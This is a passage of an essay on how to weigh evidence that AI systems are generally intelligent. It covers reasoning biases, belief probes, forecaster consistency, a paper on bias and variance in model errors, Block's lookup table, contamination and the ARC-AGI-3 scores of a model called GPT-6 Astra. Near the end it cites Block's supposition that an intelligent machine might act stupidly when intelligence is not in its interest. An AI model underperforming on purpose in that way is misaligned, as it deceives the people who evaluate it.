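Two years later, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who had been deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

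$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$$

Even so, 85% of the students chose it. This is called the conjunction fallacy.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had already argued in 1981 that experiments of this kind reveal slips in performance, not a lack of competence. He held that our standards of good reasoning come from people's own considered intuitions, so an experiment can't show that people lack the ability those standards come from. Some of the evidence fits his view. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65% of people committed the fallacy. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, about 25% did. Many people could evidently apply the rule once the question made the groups easy to picture.

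Defenders of AI can use the same evidence to argue that a contradiction in a model may be a slip, but they can't use Cohen's reason. The standards of logic don't come from language models' intuitions, so nothing guarantees that a model has logical competence. As with any other failure, defenders would need to show that the model answers consistently when the question is changed or when it has more room to work through the problem.

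In 2008 Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' susceptibility to biases, or systematic errors of reasoning, with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence tests. When each student saw only one version of a problem, higher scorers were about as prone to the framing and conjunction effects as lower scorers. Higher scorers did better on some other tasks, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe.

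The similar results for high and low scorers are a good reason not to count a model's framing effects heavily against its intelligence. It is not conclusive, because the study compared only university students, all of whom were generally intelligent. A system without general intelligence might contradict itself far more often than any of them.

### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

People who contradict themselves usually have beliefs about the matter. With a language model, that is itself in dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a pattern of activity inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief:

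- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the pattern mostly marks true statements as true.
- Coherence: what it marks as true is roughly consistent, and a change of wording that preserves the meaning doesn't change the mark.
- Uniformity: the same pattern works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing text, so altering the pattern changes the output in the expected way.

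A pattern can meet each condition more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly don't require perfect coherence, which people lack too, so a model that briefly contradicts itself could still have beliefs. A model might also give perfectly consistent answers without having any internal pattern that meets the conditions.

To look for such patterns, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had done well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the original examples. This shows that those probes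 failed to find a belief, but the models may still have had one. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has representations that meet their conditions.

They also point out that a standard language model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. A person who gives opposite answers on Monday and Tuesday has usually forgotten the first answer or changed her mind. A model that does so had no access to Monday's answer when it gave Tuesday's, unless the software around it saved the text. But its network is the same on both days, and so is whatever it learned about the subject in training. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require beliefs to be stable over time, and they note that philosophers agree much less about consistency over time than about consistency at one time.

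A chatbot's contradictory statements may not come from a single believer. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested treating a chatbot as a character that the model plays, one of a great many it could play. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A person playing honestly would have chosen an object at the start, whereas the model could still continue the game in several ways.

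On this view, two conversations that contradict each other may be like two novels by the same writer, in which the narrators disagree. Experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning switched GPT-4o to a very different character, a "toxic persona", make this idea more plausible.

But this explanation makes it harder to credit the system with knowledge. If no single believer gave the contradictory answers, none gave the correct ones either. A defender who relies on this explanation should base the claim of general intelligence on what the system can do, not on what it believes or understands. Whether one character or two gave the answers also makes little difference to a user who receives opposite tax advice on Monday and Tuesday.

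### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

A tester can measure a contradiction between forecasts in money. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.60 that a bill will become law this year and, asked separately, 0.55 that it won't. If it treats these as fair prices in dollars for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the bill becomes law this year and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, it will pay $1.15 for the pair. Exactly one ticket wins, so the system loses $0.15 whatever happens to the bill. If its probabilities had added up to 0.85, it would have sold both tickets for $0.85 and owed $1, which is the same loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

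Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test. Their measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster under the rules of a particular kind of market. For an event and its opposite, it is

$$V(p,q)=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gives to the event and $q$ the probability it gives to the opposite. When they add up to 1, $V$ is 0. Paleka and colleagues count a violation at 0.01 or more, which is about what a forecaster scores by giving 0.5 and 0.6. The forecasts about the bill score 0.023.

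The measure also gives the same error a higher score when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they miss 1 by the same amount as 0.5 and 0.6, but they score 0.057, more than five times as much. This is reasonable, since a forecaster that says 1% claims to be almost certain.

They asked models the questions separately and applied ten checks to the answers. They took some questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, violated each of three checks.

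| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question should get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event should not be more likely than something it implies | 27% | 18% |

These rates are high, even allowing for the low threshold. But more consistent forecasters were not always more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. One check was whether the probability of two events together equalled the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Forecasters that violated this rule less were usually more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. On the check for an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but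 −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves less were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and warn that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

They also tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent. Their program asked the model logically related questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't, and adjusted the forecasts to fit together. This reduced violations of the checks that the program targeted, but didn't reliably reduce others or make the forecasts more accurate. A forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. In the study of Potemkin understanding, DeepSeek-R1 was likewise consistent but often wrong.

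Contradictory forecasts prove that at least one probability is wrong, but they don't show how much the forecaster knows. They count most against claims that the system can do tasks that combine judgements, such as planning a budget or assessing a chain of risks, because the steps would start from conflicting estimates.

### Constant and varying errors

A system can also contradict itself when someone asks it exactly the same question again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether AI systems fail consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably, as a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

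They split a system's error into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias here has only its statistical meaning, the distance between a system's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how much the answers spread around their average. The table applies the formula to a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Five answers | Average answer | Total error | Constant part | Varying part |
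|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 9, 11, 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, the squared distances from 10 are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 2. Since the average answer is exactly right, all that error is variance. The five answers of 13 never contradict one another, so all their error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues call the varying share of the total "error-incoherence". It is 100% in the first row, 0% in the second and 33% in the third. Answers on real tests are rarely single numbers, so the researchers adapted the method. They used a version of the formula that works with probabilities for multiple-choice questions, and for programming they recorded which of a set of tests the system's code passed.

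The split matters for judging ability because averaging removes only the varying part of the error. Averaging the first row gives the right answer, but averaging the second still gives 13. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. As they averaged more answers, the varying part fell in proportion and the constant part stayed the same. A varying error is therefore stronger evidence than a constant one that the system could have done better. But a system that acts in the world often gets only one attempt, such as when it sends an email, so it can't average several.

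Their clearest finding is that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. They found this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. Question difficulty might explain this, since harder questions generally get longer reasoning. So they also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning varied more, though they were about as accurate. In one example about disconnecting the AI, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

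The effect of model size is less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, varying error made up a smaller share of the total on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As the networks got larger, their constant error fell much faster than their varying error, as if they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

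*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in inconsistent ways on complex tasks, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word, since a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that most of the experiments on model size show incoherence staying level or falling as models grow, and that a small model's consistent errors may come from a lack of ability, in which case they are not evidence about its goals.

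The complaint about the word "incoherence" is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 8 is constant and 2 varies, and a larger model has an error of 1, of which 0.4 is constant and 0.6 varies. The larger model's error-incoherence is 60% and the smaller one's is 20%, even though the larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less. A critic who read that larger models are "more incoherent" could easily conclude that they are less intelligent.

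In the comments on the post, one of the researchers accepted part of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The measure doesn't show whether the errors within a single conversation agree with one another. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the paper but defended the findings. He agreed that the broken model is coherent in their sense. His only claim about model size was that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, but he called the link between longer tasks and incoherence extremely robust.

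The post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't establish its conclusion. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the paper's main observation but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a tester who finds a high varying share still has to look for the cause.

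The finding about length is the most relevant to a claim of general intelligence. A system whose errors vary on short questions can often compensate by answering several times. If its errors vary more the longer it works, the problem is worst on the long, many-step jobs that the word "autonomous" in OpenAI's charter suggests. These experiments used models from 2025, so they don't show whether the finding still holds for the leading systems of autumn 2026.

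### Where the contradiction occurs

Contradictions within one conversation are the hardest to excuse. If a system says that 91 is prime and later says that 91 is 7 times 13, the first claim is part of the text it is working from when it makes the second, unless the conversation has grown too long for it to process. A lack of memory between conversations doesn't excuse the contradiction, and neither does a change of character that nobody asked for.

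The second statement may still be a correction, so a tester should check whether the system can resolve the conflict. Kukla's minimum suggests pointing it out and asking which statement is right. The tester should also accuse the system of contradicting itself when it hasn't, for instance after it has consistently called 97 prime. If it apologises and changes its answer both times, it is deferring to the tester rather than removing an inconsistency. If it corrects itself only about 91, the tester can later ask it to list the primes between 90 and 100. The only one is 97, so a system that includes 91 has not kept the correction. Failing such checks across many subjects would suggest that a system falls short of even minimal rationality, and would count against it under any definition that requires extended reasoning.

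When the contradiction appears between two wordings of a question, chance has to come off first. Suppose a system says yes 70% of the time however anyone puts the question. Two separate answers will then differ with a probability of

$$2\times 0.7\times 0.3=0.42$$

so 42% of pairs will contradict each other even though the wording has no effect. A tester should therefore ask each version many times. If one wording gets 70% yes and another gets 20%, the system is responding to something besides the meaning. How much this counts depends on what people do with the same pair of questions, since at least half of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have reversed their choice about the disease. Rewording a plain question of fact is a stricter test. People who know how to check for factors would hardly give different answers about 91 depending on whether the question says "prime" or "divisible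 only by 1 and itself".

Contradictions between roles are often not faults. If a user asks a system to speak as a geologist and then as a preacher who believes in a young Earth, it should give two different ages for the planet. Refusing to do so would show less ability. The tester can then end the role-play and ask for the Earth's age directly. The system should answer about 4.5 billion years, whichever role it played last. If its answer depends on that role, it has failed to separate what a character would say from what is true.

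Users can also trigger a role without asking for one. A system may recommend one treatment to someone who mentions being a nurse and another to someone who mentions distrusting doctors. It may be right to explain things differently to each of them, but the facts about the treatments are the same for both. If it gives them conflicting facts to suit each listener, at least one of them gets false information. Asking the system in a separate conversation which account is correct helps to show whether it lacked the knowledge or had it but said something else.

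## Weighing good and bad outputs together

Most of the systems in dispute have a mixed record. The same model may invent a court case, give two people opposite tax advice and solve an olympiad problem that few people could. Weighing these outputs against each other makes sense only if outputs are the right kind of evidence, which some philosophers doubt. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates the question of what it would be for a machine to be intelligent from the question of how we could find out that it was. A system's answers may help with the second question even if they don't settle the first.

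### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that good answers are not enough for intelligence. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words and only so much time. Suppose a large team of programmers picks out the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them on a machine's tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three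 lines typed so far, picks one and types its fourth line.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

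Block does not require a machine to think the way people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us, even if their minds worked very differently. He also accepts that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had designed it. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible answers involves no intelligence. If he is right, any definition of intelligence that mentions only answers is false.

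An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposes, very roughly, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition has to cover every possible case, so a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to refute it.

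This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but not to someone who treats good conversation as evidence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a similar argument by Copeland and Proudfoot. They hold that Turing needed to claim only that a machine thinks if it does well in the imitation game in the real world, where Block's table is too big to exist.

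McDermott, a computer scientist, also doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind. In principle, other software could convert that program into a table of all its replies, without any person having to think them up. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the program. A follower of Block could answer that the thinking happened when the replies were worked out, and that the table only replays them, much as Jones replays the grandmasters' moves.

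Whoever is right about the table, today's language models are not tables of this kind. A model made up of a trillion 16-bit numbers holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. It could still have stored the answers to particular test questions, which is how Block's worry applies to real systems.

### How an answer came about

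Tim Maudlin used the lookup table against Chen and colleagues in his comments at Daily Nous. They infer intelligence in machines from behaviour, as we do with other people. Maudlin replies that this inference is sound only if it takes account of everything we know. When a person gives a clever answer, we usually know that a human brain produced it and that she wasn't reading it from her phone. In a grocery shop, he says, a quick look is normally enough to tell whether something was grown, but it would not be if we knew that many people were making imitation fruit.

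The two sides have more in common than this suggests, because both treat intelligence as an explanation of what someone says and does. *Deflating Deflationism* illustrates this reasoning, called inference to the best explanation, with an example from Harnad. If we had written to a pen pal all our lives, we would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind. It would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote equally good letters just because it was a machine. But we should give up this conclusion if we find a special reason to think appearances are misleading, and Maudlin believes we already have one.

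How far he is right depends on the question. As with the invented court case, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier an intelligent system is to give the answer than an unintelligent one. If a woman answers a famous riddle in an exam room, she may have worked it out or heard it before. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen the riddle, so the same answer is weaker evidence of reasoning. If someone wrote the problem that morning, neither could have copied the answer, so the model's answer is nearly as strong evidence as the woman's.

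Maudlin is right that knowing how a system produced an output is evidence about whether the system is intelligent. He is less convincing in his reply to another commenter, who asks whether a machine's results could ever be good enough to persuade him on their own. He says they could not, and adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system doesn't have to be bigger than the visible universe to give generally good answers. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

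Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Maudlin's demand prescriptive, since it concerns how a system works, and would tell him to improve the test if passing it is not enough. This is good practical advice, because new questions will defeat any lookup table anyone could build, but it does not answer Block, whose hypothetical table already contains replies to the new questions.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also consider how a system came to give its answers. They give a model less credit than a person for passing a law exam, because developers often tune models narrowly to the kinds of questions on the exam. That judgment is reasonable, but it is based on the model's history rather than its answers.

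Knowledge of how a model works can also count in its favour. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, cites studies of components inside language models that help them pick up new patterns from a prompt. When a model succeeds with a pattern it has not seen before, a stored answer is a poor explanation. The contributor also mentions evidence against the idea that models represent the world systematically, so the research on model internals is mixed.

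Saying that a language model only predicts the next token is much less informative. *Deflating Deflationism* objects that this description and an explanation in terms of reasoning can both be true. Someone who completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." is predicting the next word and also solving a small problem in logic. The description also applies to every answer a model gives, so we can't use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong. "It copied the answer" is a better sceptical explanation, because it implies that the model will do worse when someone changes the question.

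### Whether a fragile success debunks itself

Sceptics often do change the question, and if the model then fails, they conclude that its original success meant nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this the robustness strategy and sets it out in three steps:

1. A system that has an ability should do well at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. This system fails at one of those tasks.
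3. So we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes at the others.

For example, if a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, her tutor may reasonably suspect that she cheated, or that he has been reusing questions and she has memorised the answers. Her failures on the other tests give him a reason to reinterpret the marks that had impressed him.

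The argument works well on an old riddle. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it reliably. But they also gave it for versions in which the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. Since the original riddle is well known, a model could have answered it either by reasoning or from memory, so the correct answer was never good evidence of reasoning. Reasoning should have led to a different answer for the altered versions, so the models' failure on them suggests that they answered the original from memory.

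However, this only casts doubt on successes that memory could explain. It gives us little reason to think that the model also remembered the answer to an unpublished physics problem. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the story is about Noah. In another experiment, people who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" later confidently remember "sleep", which was not on it. These errors show that people often rely on familiar associations, but we don't conclude that they can do nothing else.

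The first step of the argument is too strong, because no person succeeds at every type of task for which an ability is enough. "Every" should be "nearly every", and one failure should then change our confidence only a little. We also have to decide which tasks the ability covers, which *Deflating Deflationism* calls the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we define belief to include this discomfort, a machine that doesn't feel it has no beliefs, however well it answers questions. A critic who says that real reasoners are never misled by irrelevant details faces a similar problem, since many people who reason well sometimes are.

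Results are often mixed. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 famous riddles, and 60 of 100 altered versions that have different answers. A model that relied entirely on memory would get nearly all the altered riddles wrong, while one that reasoned reliably would get about 95 right. A score of 60 fits neither, so the model can probably often solve such riddles but sometimes gives a remembered answer instead.

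Defenders can make an argument of the same form from the system's successes. A system that cannot reason should fail at every new problem that requires reasoning. This system solved one, so its failures elsewhere probably have some other cause. Choosing between the two arguments requires knowing how often the system succeeds and fails, and on which tasks.

### Test questions the model has already seen

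A success count is misleading if the model's training text included the questions, a problem researchers call data contamination. A model that has memorised an exam is like a small version of Block's table, because it gives stored answers.

Suppose that a model gets 90 out of 100 on an exam. Sixty of the questions appeared in its training text with their answers, and it got all of those right. It therefore got 30 of the other 40, or 75%. If a model scores $s$ overall and has memorised a share $m$ of the questions, its score on the rest is

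$$q=\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

If the system had memorised 80 questions instead of 60, the same overall score of 90% would mean it got only 50% of the rest right. Outsiders can rarely make this correction, because developers usually keep their training data private. As *Deflating Deflationism* notes, clear proof that a model has seen a test is rare.

A memorised answer should count as no evidence, not as a failure. A law student who saw the exam paper in advance may know the law perfectly well, but her mark doesn't show whether she does.

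The best remedy is to write new questions, but nobody has a precise rule for how new they must be. Changing the characters' names in a familiar story is probably not enough. The new questions should also be as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise, a tester could mistake the effect of added difficulty, such as the larger numbers in the Apple study, for a sign of memorisation. Familiarity also affects people's scores on reasoning tests, so a standard strict enough to remove every benefit of experience would make people look less able too.

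Contamination weakens some evidence for AGI more than other evidence. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model tested on the latest ones cannot simply have copied the solutions. A high mark on a professional exam whose past papers are online is much weaker evidence.

### A thousand absurd answers a day

Critics' collections of failures have a different problem, which is selection. A system that answers a billion questions a day and gives one absurd answer in a million will give 1,000 absurd answers a day, and a critic can publish the 50 worst. A system a hundred times worse would give 100,000, and a critic could still publish 50. A collection of 50 would almost certainly appear in either case, so its existence hardly helps us tell which system we have.

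A collection of bad answers can refute the claim that a system never does something, and it can suggest what to test next. But we can't tell how often the system gives bad answers unless we know how many answers the critic looked at. Fifty absurd answers among 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would be alarming.

Companies also select evidence, because they announce their systems' best results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn sceptics against relying on one bizarre failure, but they also say that enthusiasts cannot use an IQ score as evidence of broadly humanlike abilities. A selected success is better evidence than a selected failure in one respect. If a system produces a correct proof of a hard new theorem, luck is a poor explanation, so the system must have been able to produce it with whatever help it received. But the proof does not show how many attempts failed, or whether the system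 can complete a tax return.

### Twenty tasks drawn at random

A failure rate is much more informative if the tester chooses tasks at random from everything the definition covers. Suppose both sides agree on the definition and on how much help the system may have. They also agree that a generally intelligent system would be expected to fail 5% of the tasks, and a system that is not generally intelligent 30%. The system then fails 6 of 20 tasks.

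If the tasks are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of the 6 failures and 14 successes under each view and compare the results:

$$\frac{0.30^6\times 0.70^{14}}{0.05^6\times 0.95^{14}}=6^6\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{14}\approx 46{,}656\times 0.0139\approx 650$$

The result favours the rival view by about 650 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of general intelligence should end up with odds of about 6.5 to 1 against it. The table shows how other numbers of failures would change the result.

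| Failures in 20 tasks | View favoured | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generally intelligent | 450 to 1 |
| 1 | Generally intelligent | 55 to 1 |
| 2 | Generally intelligent | 7 to 1 |
| 3 | Not generally intelligent | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 | Not generally intelligent | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | Not generally intelligent | 650 to 1 |

Each failure multiplies the odds against general intelligence by 6, and each success multiplies them by about 0.74, so it takes almost six successes to cancel out one failure. Failures count for more because the tasks are easy for a generally intelligent system, so it would be surprising for such a system to fail.

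On very hard tasks the reverse can be true. Suppose that a generally intelligent system should solve 30% of them and a system without general intelligence only 5%. Then 6 successes in 20 favour general intelligence by 650 to 1. So an olympiad medal can be strong evidence for general intelligence and a miscounted bowl of apples strong evidence against it, and neither automatically cancels out the other. A fair test needs both easy and hard tasks, in proportions that the two sides agree on beforehand.

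The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The assumption is reasonable if the tester draws each task separately, even if several failures turn out to have the same cause. It is not reasonable if tasks come in batches. Suppose that the tester drew one contract and asked six questions about it, and that the system got all six wrong because it had misread a single clause. It would be fairer to count this as one failure. That leaves 1 failure and 14 successes, and the odds become

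$$6\times 0.0139\approx 0.083$$

which favours general intelligence by about 12 to 1. The same 20 answers now support the opposite conclusion. Successes can come in batches too, so ten correct answers about one theorem should not count as ten separate demonstrations of mathematical ability.

The rates of 5% and 30% also need justification. The lower rate could come from competent people doing the same tasks, and the higher one from older systems that both sides agree are not generally intelligent. Both rates need to be set before the test, because a critic who waited for the result could choose 30% to match 6 failures in 20. Chen and colleagues complain of sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", and a critic who names a rate in advance cannot be accused of this. A defender also retreats if they decide after the test that general intelligence is compatible with failing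 30% of the tasks.

Odds as high as 650 to 1 still compare only the two views in the calculation. The same result favours a failure rate of 30% over one of 20% by less than 2 to 1. It is therefore strong evidence that the system fails more than 5% of the tasks, but weak evidence about how many it fails.

### What success and failure can prove

Whether failures can prove more than successes depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means meeting a minimum standard on every task, then a system that keeps failing even one task, after all the help that both sides allowed, is not a general intelligence. Successes cannot prove that a system is one, however many there are, because there will always be another task that nobody has tried.

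If a system only has to do well on nearly all tasks, one weakness is no longer decisive, and successes can provide strong support. Suppose that the limit is a failure rate of 5%. A system at that limit would have a probability of

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.049$$

of completing 59 random tasks without a failure, so a perfect run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. In the other direction, a system that failed 5% of the time would fail 6 or more tasks out of 20 only about once in 3,000 tests. Neither result is a proof, but both are much stronger evidence than any one output could be.

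A weighted average, such as Legg and Hutter's, gives neither success nor failure a built-in advantage, because each can offset the other. A system's average can stay high despite a widely shared ridiculous answer, or stay low despite a famous proof.

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes practice into account. Under this definition, a system's failure at a task is more informative than its success if it has practised the task for a long time. Success is more informative if the task is unfamiliar and the system has only a few examples to learn from.

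Block and Maudlin hold that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers, so no series of successes is enough by itself. Failures are not conclusive either, because, as Block points out, an intelligent machine might act stupidly if it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest. On this view, outputs can be evidence for or against intelligence, but only what happens inside the system can settle the question. Block suggests that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. That is enough to exclude a lookup table, but to exclude a language model on the same grounds, a critic has to say what kind of processing would count and show that the model lacks it.

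## A worked judgement: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched its language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he believed that the model met the bar for AGI. Live Science quotes a more cautious prediction from him. When people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, he said, "I think it might be about this model". Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim that the model is AGI.

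Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived. Expansión, reporting on the debate over Astra, notes that he gave no specific definition or further evidence. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the term days before the launch as "very poorly defined" and as irrelevant marketing. If Altman is right, nobody can say whether Brockman's claim is true until someone specifies what it means.

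### Which definition the claim needs

Brockman seems to have in mind a definition other than the one in OpenAI's charter, which would be the obvious choice. According to Diario TI, he told the newsletter Stratechery that definitions differ, and that the moment of general agreement he and his colleagues once imagined has not come. He emphasised how a system behaves and its ability to learn and adapt, which is closer to Chollet's definition.

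The charter's definition requires evidence of how Astra compares with people at paid work, whereas Chollet's requires evidence of how it handles unfamiliar tasks with little practice. Astra's most impressive results are of the second kind. A defender may choose the definition that suits Astra best, but can't then use those results to claim that Astra outperforms people at most jobs.

### Two scores from one model

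ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The score depends on how few actions the player needs as well as on which levels the player completes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the test.)

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It gives Astra all the information it needs to solve each game, but Astra has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

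| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the lower scores don't show that Astra can't play these games. It loses points mainly when it has to rely on its own notes. The adapter doesn't appear to supply solutions, since OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

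A critic can reply that a general intelligence should know what to write down. ARC Prize partly agrees, because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, even though they had no scratch pad. The score with the adapter is therefore the fairer comparison with people for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score is more relevant to whether it can manage a long job from its own notes.

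Only scores from the standard harness allow a fair comparison between models. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges making the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large difference. TNW also mentions an Nvidia harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If clearing the games with help were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would have a similar claim, unless Nvidia's harness contributed more to the result than Astra's did.

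The stronger result is how few actions Astra needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games. Under a definition of intelligence that emphasises learning from little experience, this is much better evidence than a high mark on a familiar exam.

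ARC Prize nevertheless writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave most human skills untested.

### Work at a computer

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score at any reasoning effort on each test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer and gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows with many steps. The next best model in OpenAI's AutomationBench table scored 31.4%.

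These scores show progress, but the charter's definition depends on a comparison with humans, and OpenAI gives no human scores alongside them. Astra is far behind office workers if they would score 90% on AutomationBench, but already ahead if they would score 30%.

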